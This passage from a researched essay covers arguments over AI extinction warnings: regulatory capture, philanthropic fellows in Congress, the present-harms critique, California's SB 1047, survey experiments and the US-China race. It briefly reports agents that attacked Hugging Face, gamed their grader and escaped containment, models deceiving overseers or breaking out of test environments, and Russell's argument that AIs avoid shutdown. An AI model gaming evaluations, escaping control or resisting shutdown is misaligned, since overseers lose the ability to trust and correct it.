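Many of the people who issued warnings had no AI product to sell. Bengio and Russell are professors, Hinton left Google, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, though not his OpenAI equity. Andreessen countered that safety researchers are paid to be "doomers". He is partly right, since their careers and grants depend on people taking the danger seriously, and Russell's research center at Berkeley started with money from a foundation concerned about AI risk. But a professor's grant does not grow with OpenAI's share price, so this motive differs from the one alleged by people who call the warnings marketing.

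In September 2026 the companies' motive became even harder to identify. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year "given everything happening with safety", which would be an odd result if the warnings were meant to impress investors. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning *American Prospect*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money so fast that finances, rather than safety, might be the real reason to slow down. That is possible. But if fear serves the companies both when they raise money and when they delay raising it, almost anything they do will seem to confirm the charge.

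### Rules that keep competitors out

Andreessen's argument about capture was better, because it did not require everyone to be lying. He used the economist Bruce Yandle's story of the Baptists and the bootleggers. Baptists campaigned to stop legal alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because they sold illegal alcohol. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI. The bootleggers, who he thought usually win, are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a handful of AI companies and shut out the rest.

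A license could have this effect in a few ways. Tests, audits and lawyers cost a startup nearly as much as they cost a large company, which has far more revenue to pay for them. The regulator needs staff who understand the largest models, and most of those people work for the companies that make them. Developers of open-source models have the worst problem, because they cannot recall a model or switch off every copy once anyone can download it. A rule that requires either one therefore amounts to a ban on open-source models.

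Two prominent AI scientists made this case in the same week of October 2023. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting regulatory capture and that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

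Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit the theory. Ng answered that he had not called it a conspiracy and knew Hinton was sincere. He thought that Hinton was wrong about extinction and that others were using such fears to promote licensing that would crush open source. This position is more careful than the one in the newspaper, and it no longer includes the claim that companies created the fear.

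Both men kept up the argument. In 2024, Ng opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In November 2025, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, reacted with alarm to Anthropic's report that Chinese hackers had used Claude to run a largely automated spying campaign. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture."

The charge became stronger in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that competitors agree on limits to the pace of progress. Whatever its purpose, such an agreement would look a lot like the ones antitrust law exists to prevent. Wimbish and Dayen called the proposal "cartelization" and pointed to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a standards organization to regulate themselves. On the right, Ann Coulter (2026) titled her column *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*. In October, Hallas (2026) reported in *Big Tech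 is leading AI safety guardrail calls* that critics saw the safety push as a way to sideline American companies that favor open-source models.

If the companies' goal was licensing, though, their later lobbying worked against it. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026) reports that on May 8, 2025, he and other technology executives brought the Senate Commerce Committee a list of requests that began with getting rid of regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* also contrasts Altman's earlier support in Washington for broad regulation with the industry's current efforts to avoid it.

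OpenAI, the supposed bootlegger, and the firm of its accuser, Andreessen, both opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required safety plans only from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) found that lobbyists for both companies belong to the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit that has paid for congressional aides to tour AI companies. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that another industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin, where they met Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that want Congress to override state AI rules.

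This record is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI spread fear to get strict rules. It fits a more modest form of capture, in which a company prefers no rules but wants to help write any that are coming. A company can want a weak federal law without talking about extinction. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks on an AI bill in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself.

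Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It told California's governor that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it has continued to ask for oversight. A company might do that to burden its rivals or because it was frightened. The text of a proposal is a better guide than the proposer's motive. Rules that apply only above a very high spending threshold do little to keep startups out, while requiring a license for anyone who trains a useful model could keep out nearly all of them.

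### The fellows Open Philanthropy paid for

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was a leading institution in *effective altruism*, a movement to do the most good per dollar or hour, which has funded much of the work on AI risk.

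Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who organized the Senate forums with Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. According to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023), Blumenthal had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. Critics told Politico that it was still a conflict of interest, and that the network was steering Washington toward a focus on long-term risks.

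The foundation also had links to the companies. It had given money to OpenAI in its early years, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* notes. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

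Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that the fellows belonged to a separate organization, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. That was true, but Horizon depended heavily on Open Philanthropy and its donors. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, another of the couple's organizations, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy had also run its own technology policy fellowship, which placed 15 people from its first class in similar jobs.

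In its defense, Horizon said that it took no policy positions, did not screen applicants for ideology, and let the offices that hosted fellows direct their work. By the Washington Examiner's count, nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays criticizing the apocalyptic arguments. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder had an interest, whatever the fellows' views.

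The reporting shows that a foundation worried about extinction paid for access to the offices writing AI policy, but not that the fellows changed what those offices wrote. Blumenthal's licensing plan is the most suspicious example, since his fellow came from OpenAI and Altman had asked for licenses. But Bengio, Russell and Marcus had told Blumenthal's subcommittee similar things in public. The money was also modest by Washington standards. Lazzaro points out that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. In December 2023, Politico reported that large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were also helping to fund AI fellows in the Senate through a science association.

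By 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). That November, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive later said the name "effective altruism" had "a lot of baggage", The Next Web reported.

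### Skeptics in Congress, September 2026

After Coxon's resignation, Republican lawmakers used all of these arguments in interviews published in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking" from giant companies that wanted the government to protect their dominance. Rick Scott of Florida said people had constantly asked him for regulation when he was governor, and that this meant they did not want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina leaned toward the marketing claim and wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products", but he also wanted their engineers to focus on safety.

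Scott also objected that nobody with a family should be building a thing that would kill them. Troy Downing, a Montana congressman and former research scientist, made a similar argument to Fox News Digital. He said anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own shop, "so there's something else going on there" (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called the fears overstated and said companies that wanted to slow down should do so without the government, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

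The companies usually answer that a lab that stops alone falls behind while its rivals carry on. This explains how someone frightened of AI could keep building it. The excuse became weaker after the heads of the main rivals all agreed on September 12 that the industry should slow down, and their companies then did not noticeably do so. Downing's objection therefore gives some reason to doubt the heads' resolve, and perhaps their sincerity. It doesn't apply to Hinton or Bengio, who have no AI company to shut down.

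More than a dozen Republicans told MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, although Trump had called the danger a hoax, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to regulate itself first. Jay Obernolte of California, who sponsored a bill on AI safety, told reporters that the sooner Congress acted, the better.

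The senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee, who would not be named, was also skeptical. Speaking of Coxon, the lawmaker told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who made extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. This objection was not about money. Dismissing extreme predictions will spare a busy politician many unfounded warnings, but it would also mean rejecting a true warning of an extreme event. The same lawmaker admitted that Congress needed to understand AI better, and supported a special committee on it partly because that committee could "do that work for me".

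### What a motive can show

A speaker's interest affects how much weight their word deserves, but it does not make what they say false. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and then hears a company warn of one. If the company would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, the senator's estimate should stay at 5%. If the company is twice as likely to give the warning when the danger is real, the estimate should rise to about 9.5%. It should fall below 5% only if the company is *less* likely to warn when the danger is real. That could be true of a company that warns purely to advertise and would keep quiet about a real defect, but someone has to argue for it, and showing that the company profits is not enough.

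The critics have interests too, though they might still be right. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups that licensing could hurt. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away, and Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies.

A speaker's motives matter most when listeners have only that person's word, as when Coxon described what executives admitted in private, and less when there are records to check. METR based its findings about the agents that attacked Hugging Face on OpenAI's records, so the findings depend on those records being genuine but not on whether Altman really fears AI.

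### Sincere but mistaken

Andreessen's technical argument was thin. He wrote that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, criticized him for saying nothing else about the actual issue and spending the rest of his effort psychoanalyzing people who were worried. A chess program still selects moves that help it win, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face still went after the grader, though neither is alive. In 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the essay, so he has apparently not changed his mind.

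In his essay for Andreessen Horowitz, he did ask a good question: what is the testable hypothesis, and how would anyone know they were getting into a danger zone? In 2023, the people issuing warnings had little to offer in answer. They can now test whether a model deceives its overseers, notices that it is being tested or breaks out of a locked environment, and some models have done these things. Such tests can detect steps toward a loss of control but cannot show how likely those steps are to end in one.

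LeCun's argument had more substance. In 2023 he said it was premature to debate existential risk before anyone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He thought language models do not understand the physical world and cannot really plan. He also thought the wish to dominate comes from human evolution, not intelligence, so engineers could build very capable systems without it. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds AI on different principles, because he considers language models a dead end.

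The part about weak abilities now looks wrong, since agents built on language models planned well enough to break into several companies. The part about domination is still a serious argument. Russell replies that a machine does not need a wish to dominate, because almost any task gives it a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. The agents' behavior supports Russell on a small scale, but getting a passing grade is far from gaining power over people.

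The best version of the technical argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to rebuild the factories around it. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organizations to change how they work are separate stages, and that the later ones are slow, especially where mistakes can kill people.

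This slowness is also their answer to the fear of losing control. An AI system has to prove reliable at less important tasks before anyone lets it run something important, and a system that wildly misunderstands its instructions would fail at those tasks first. They also think alignment is only one way to control a machine. Companies can restrict its access, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to shut it down, as they do with other dangerous equipment. Because they admit they could be wrong, they prefer policies that help in either case, such as stronger defenses against cyberattacks. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one of them would then do more damage.

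In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors on their many points of agreement. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that if companies built and deployed a truly general AI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. They mainly disagreed about whether that was likely, and they did so without accusing each other of bad faith.

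The events of 2026 challenge the essay's reliance on slow adoption. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training, as Anthropic does with Claude. If the companies automate their research, AI could become far more capable while most organizations are still deciding whether to use last year's version. The Hugging Face attack is more ambiguous. The ordinary precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor count on failed, but the damage was small, investigators could reconstruct what had happened, and one cause was a mundane flaw that OpenAI could fix. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on future failures also being small enough to learn from, and the people issuing the warnings fear that one will be too large for that.

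## The charge that the warnings draw attention from present harms

Other critics think that even sincere warnings do damage. Most of them study harms that AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, biased decisions about benefits, and poorly paid data labeling. They argue that legislators' time, newspaper space and foundation money are limited, so whatever goes to a speculative catastrophe is lost to people whom AI is hurting today. They also say that talk about what machines might one day decide to do obscures the responsibility of companies and officials for what happens now.

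### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected on March 31, 2023, through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are real and present, and come from the people and corporations deploying automated systems.

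PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduced their list of those harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few; synthetic text and images reinforce oppression and make it harder to know what is true; and power collects in a few hands, which worsens inequality. They called it dangerous to be distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). They also argued that writing about a program as if it had a mind makes people trust its output too readily and blame the program instead of its builders. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

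The reply was a little unfair to the letter, whose first questions were about propaganda and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower complaint in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs were all risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

Gebru and her co-authors also connected the letter to *longtermism*, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. That objection has less force against the warnings of 2026, because Hubinger and Hinton were talking about the next ten years, and people can worry about dying in that time without caring about the far future.

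### *The AI Con*

Bender later wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at DAIR. The book begins with Schumer's doomsday forum of December 2023, which he opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their probabilities of disaster and of a good outcome. The answers on doom ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) an imaginary metric. They suspect it appeals to powerful people because such people can picture themselves saving humanity while turning away from threats to actual people.

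They cite arrests in Detroit as examples of such threats. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a search of 49 million photos had matched his driver's license to a surveillance video of a thief. The detectives admitted the mistake only after Williams held the printed picture next to his face. In February 2023, police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours after a facial recognition system matched her to someone stealing a car. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the person in the video visibly was not. Williams and Woodruff are Black, as are most known victims of such errors.

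Bender said in the KQED interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that people who predict doom and people who promise paradise hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end", since both think AI is powerful, imminent and inevitable.

Bender and Hanna claim that catastrophe is a fantasy, as well as that attention is limited. Time spent on a fantasy is wasted even when nobody had a better use for it, but if the chance of catastrophe is a few percent, taking some time from other problems might be well worth it. Bender and Hanna want people to stop asking how likely catastrophe is, but the distraction argument depends heavily on the answer.

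Their own answer rests on a low opinion of the technology. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in Scientific American, compares language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls with no ability to reason. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of the book, complains that its picture of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020. That criticism is fair, since AI has broken into Hugging Face, which a system with no ability to reason could not have done. But the arrests in Detroit were wrong regardless of what the best models can do.

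The complaint about responsibility is stronger. People naturally say that AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and can easily forget that OpenAI wrote the exercises, ran the agents and failed to contain them. But people can warn about AI agents and still hold companies responsible, as Russell did when he asked the Senate for forced recalls.

### Harris in London

Vice President Kamala Harris took up part of the argument on November 1, 2023, the day before she joined the British government's AI Safety Summit. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, first said that cyberattacks and biological weapons made with AI could endanger millions of lives. She called these threats profound and said they required global action. Then she turned to harms that "to many people, also feel existential". If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health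 plan, she asked, is that not existential for him? She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

Harris wanted "AI safety" to cover both kinds of danger, and the administration's announcements that week covered both. They included an AI Safety Institute to develop tests for models, a requirement that developers give the government their safety test results, and a program for reporting unsafe AI in hospitals. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, had also said that present harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention.

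But stretching the word "existential" to cover both dangers makes it harder to see that they need different laws. The old man needs a quick way to appeal, while a model that could help someone make a virus needs testing before its release. Harris also limited her examples of threats to humanity as a whole to people using AI as a weapon, and did not mention loss of control.

### California's SB 1047

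In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which gave the two sides a specific proposal to argue over. The bill would have required developers of models above its $100 million threshold to write safety plans, test whether a model could cause a catastrophe, take reasonable steps to prevent one, and be able to shut the model down while it was in their possession. Outside auditors would have audited them every year, and the attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers. An early version, summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), would have created a state body to oversee developers, but lawmakers removed that provision in August.

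These catastrophes were mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. Such harm would be terrible, but far less severe than extinction.

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose in Congress and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She wrote that the standard tests the bill relied on did not exist yet, and that companies would stop releasing open-source models if they could be liable for what other people did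 with them.

Other California Democrats in Congress joined her. Government Technology reported that Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and Scott Peters signed a letter with Lofgren asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to KQED.

Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren four days after her letter in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He said that the bill did not focus on "Terminator" scenarios and that the dangers it addressed were catastrophic "though not necessarily existential". He also denied that it came at the expense of present problems. He explained that Congress often combines many proposals into one large package, while the California legislature usually considers them one at a time. Legislators had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, and about 30 were still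 under consideration. They covered topics including deepfake pornography, deceptive election ads and discrimination by automated decision tools. Several of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills, which is hard to explain if the companies were using warnings of catastrophe to distract legislators from present harms.

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, four professors who supported the bill responded to investors who had called the dangers it addressed science fiction (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They called the bill the "bare minimum" and pointed out that it required no license. They also argued that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being held accountable for preventing them. That does not follow, because a company has to pay for tests and audits whether or not the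 danger is real. Their better argument was that the largest developers had already promised to do many of these things voluntarily.

Wiener won the argument about attention, since a legislature with 30 AI bills still under consideration was plainly not thinking only about catastrophe. Lofgren's doubts about the tests were more serious, because a company cannot easily prove that it has passed a test nobody has designed. Wiener replied that anyone who waited for complete standards would never legislate. He was less convincing about the "Terminator" scenarios, because the bill also covered a model that did damage on this scale while acting with little human supervision.

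Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that rules should be based on empirical data (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)).

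Newsom's point about how people use a system resembles Lofgren's complaint, but the rest of his message does not. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and his worry about small models is a reason for a broader bill. By his office's count, he had also signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, including several on Wiener's list. The bill on discrimination by automated tools failed that summer, but probably more because of business opposition than because of SB 1047.

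Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Gebru and her co-authors had asked for rules focused on transparency and for accountability from the people who build AI. SB 53 provides some of both, and fear of catastrophe did much to bring it about.

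### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

If warnings of extinction distract people, reading such warnings should make them worry less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Study 1, on February 1, 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, on May 21, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on June 13, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender but were not random samples of the population.

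Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with its opening lines. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so they would differ in content rather than tone.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question combined different judgments, so in Study 2 they asked instead about *likelihood* within the next ten years and *impact*, meaning how significant an outcome would be if it happened. Study 3 asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

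The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
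| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
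| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not generally lower concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they raised it. Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 supports the critics, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger Study 3. Even a simple average of the two estimates is a fall of only about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

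In Study 3, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They also rated the impact of the two about equally, even though one of them is the end of humanity. Many participants were probably not rating impact by the number of lives at stake.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Participants read a few headlines once and then rated each danger separately, so they could rate every danger highly. The existential headlines also took no space from other news, because the control group read nothing. Hoes made a more careful claim in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* draw attention from present problems.

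### Legislators, funders and editors

The critics worry mostly about people who have to choose between addressing present harms and extinction risk, such as a committee chair with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget. Hoes and Gilardi did not study such decision-makers, and what is known about them comes from the public record.

In Congress, present harms seem to have drawn attention from extinction more than the reverse. Senators who had invited Bengio and Russell to talk about losing control of AI asked them about elections, fraud and country music. The Take It Down Act, which became federal law in May 2025, requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on testing for loss of control had not become law when Coxon resigned in September 2026. The critics' best example is from Britain, where three of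 the four sessions on risks at the summit Harris attended dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

Foundations also kept funding work on present harms. In her London speech, Harris announced that ten foundations had committed an initial $200 million to goals such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the extinction statement. Funding did not collapse, but these grants don't show what foundations would have given if nobody had talked about extinction. Open Philanthropy, meanwhile, gave millions for fellows in Washington to a network that critics accused of favoring long-term risks.

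The evidence about editors is thinner. Gebru signed an open letter complaining that technology executives and their public relations departments had defined coverage of the risks for far too long, according to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*. But some editors took the critics' side. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the critics, describes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a dismissive *Washington Post* article a week later about elite universities' fixation on the subject. Both publications still gave space to extinction, even though they did so to criticize the attention it received.

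## The White House view that losing to China is the greater danger

On March 30, 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News told the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert was warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause in AI development. The expert was Yudkowsky, who had made the prediction in *Time* the day before. Doocy asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and the reporters laughed. She complimented Doocy on his delivery and said the government had a process for handling AI's risks and opportunities.

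Doocy was partly trying to get a laugh, so the laughter is weak evidence of what anyone in the room believed. Seven months later, President Biden signed an executive order that treated a version of the danger as real. President Trump revoked it, and since then his officials have mostly argued that Americans should worry more about China getting ahead.

### Biden's order

In May 2023 Biden dropped in on a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". In July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made him an unenforceable promise to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts.

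The order of October 30, 2023, had more force. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results. The order covered models that could help an amateur make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, could automate serious cyberattacks, or could escape human control by deceiving people.

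Biden did not mention extinction in the order, most of which covered other subjects, such as discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Companies had to report but did not need permission to release anything.

Biden wanted to beat China too. His administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in his farewell address he said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. He and Trump disagreed about whether safety rules would hinder that lead.

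### The argument for racing

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own, which made it federal policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance".

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump's advisers wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A government whose AI finds software flaws faster than anyone else's can break into a rival's power grid while repairing its own. Better AI may also make an economy grow faster, and a richer country can afford a stronger military. Americans have lived with hostile powers before and know roughly what it means to fall behind one, but nobody has seen an AI system take control of anything larger than a computer network.

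Another argument for this view is that a slowdown restrains only those who comply with it. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, said he did not know. If America paused and China did not, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. His answer is more troubling than a flat dismissal because he took the question seriously and still could not promise that the government would pause.

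Vance had made another part of the case in Paris on February 11, 2025, at the successor to the British summit on AI safety. He told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". When a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This charge of regulatory capture also bears on competition with China, because if rules crush American startups, the country loses some of the companies that might have kept it ahead. Vance also said that not all safety concerns should be dismissed, but he did not specify which ones he considered valid.

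Ted Cruz made the same case in the Senate. He titled the Commerce Committee's hearing of May 8, 2025, "Winning the AI Race", and invited Altman, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Cruz argued that America had regulated the early internet more lightly than Europe had, and that the results were plain. He said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Two years earlier, Altman had asked another Senate committee for a licensing agency. He now said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Smith thought the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted.

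Smith describes the race as a competition for market share, and a company can win customers without being the first to build a superintelligence. A country could strictly test its most extreme models and still sell ordinary AI everywhere. Officials who talk about "the race" seldom say whether they mean the race for market share or the race to superintelligence.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued more directly with the people issuing warnings than any other Trump official. In August 2025 he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said that doomers had predicted one leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the top models were in fact close together. In October he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation.

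Sacks had a point in 2025, since no company had gained a large lead. But several companies can automate their research at about the same time, and close competition might make each of them more reluctant to stop. By September 2026, Amodei attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI that helped build its successors.

The Action Plan was less dismissive than Sacks. It included federal research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and evaluations of the most capable models for national security risks. The administration wanted to know about some dangers without giving anyone the power to delay a model's release.

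### The fight over state laws

Because there was little federal law on AI, the rules that might slow American companies came from the states. The administration and its allies in Congress therefore sought *preemption*, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject.

On May 22, 2025, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws on AI. Republicans wanted to pass the bill through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the procedure excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that, to get around this, the Senate Commerce Committee made observing the moratorium a condition for receiving money from a federal broadband program. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Transformer that the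 new money looked like a fig leaf for coercing the states.

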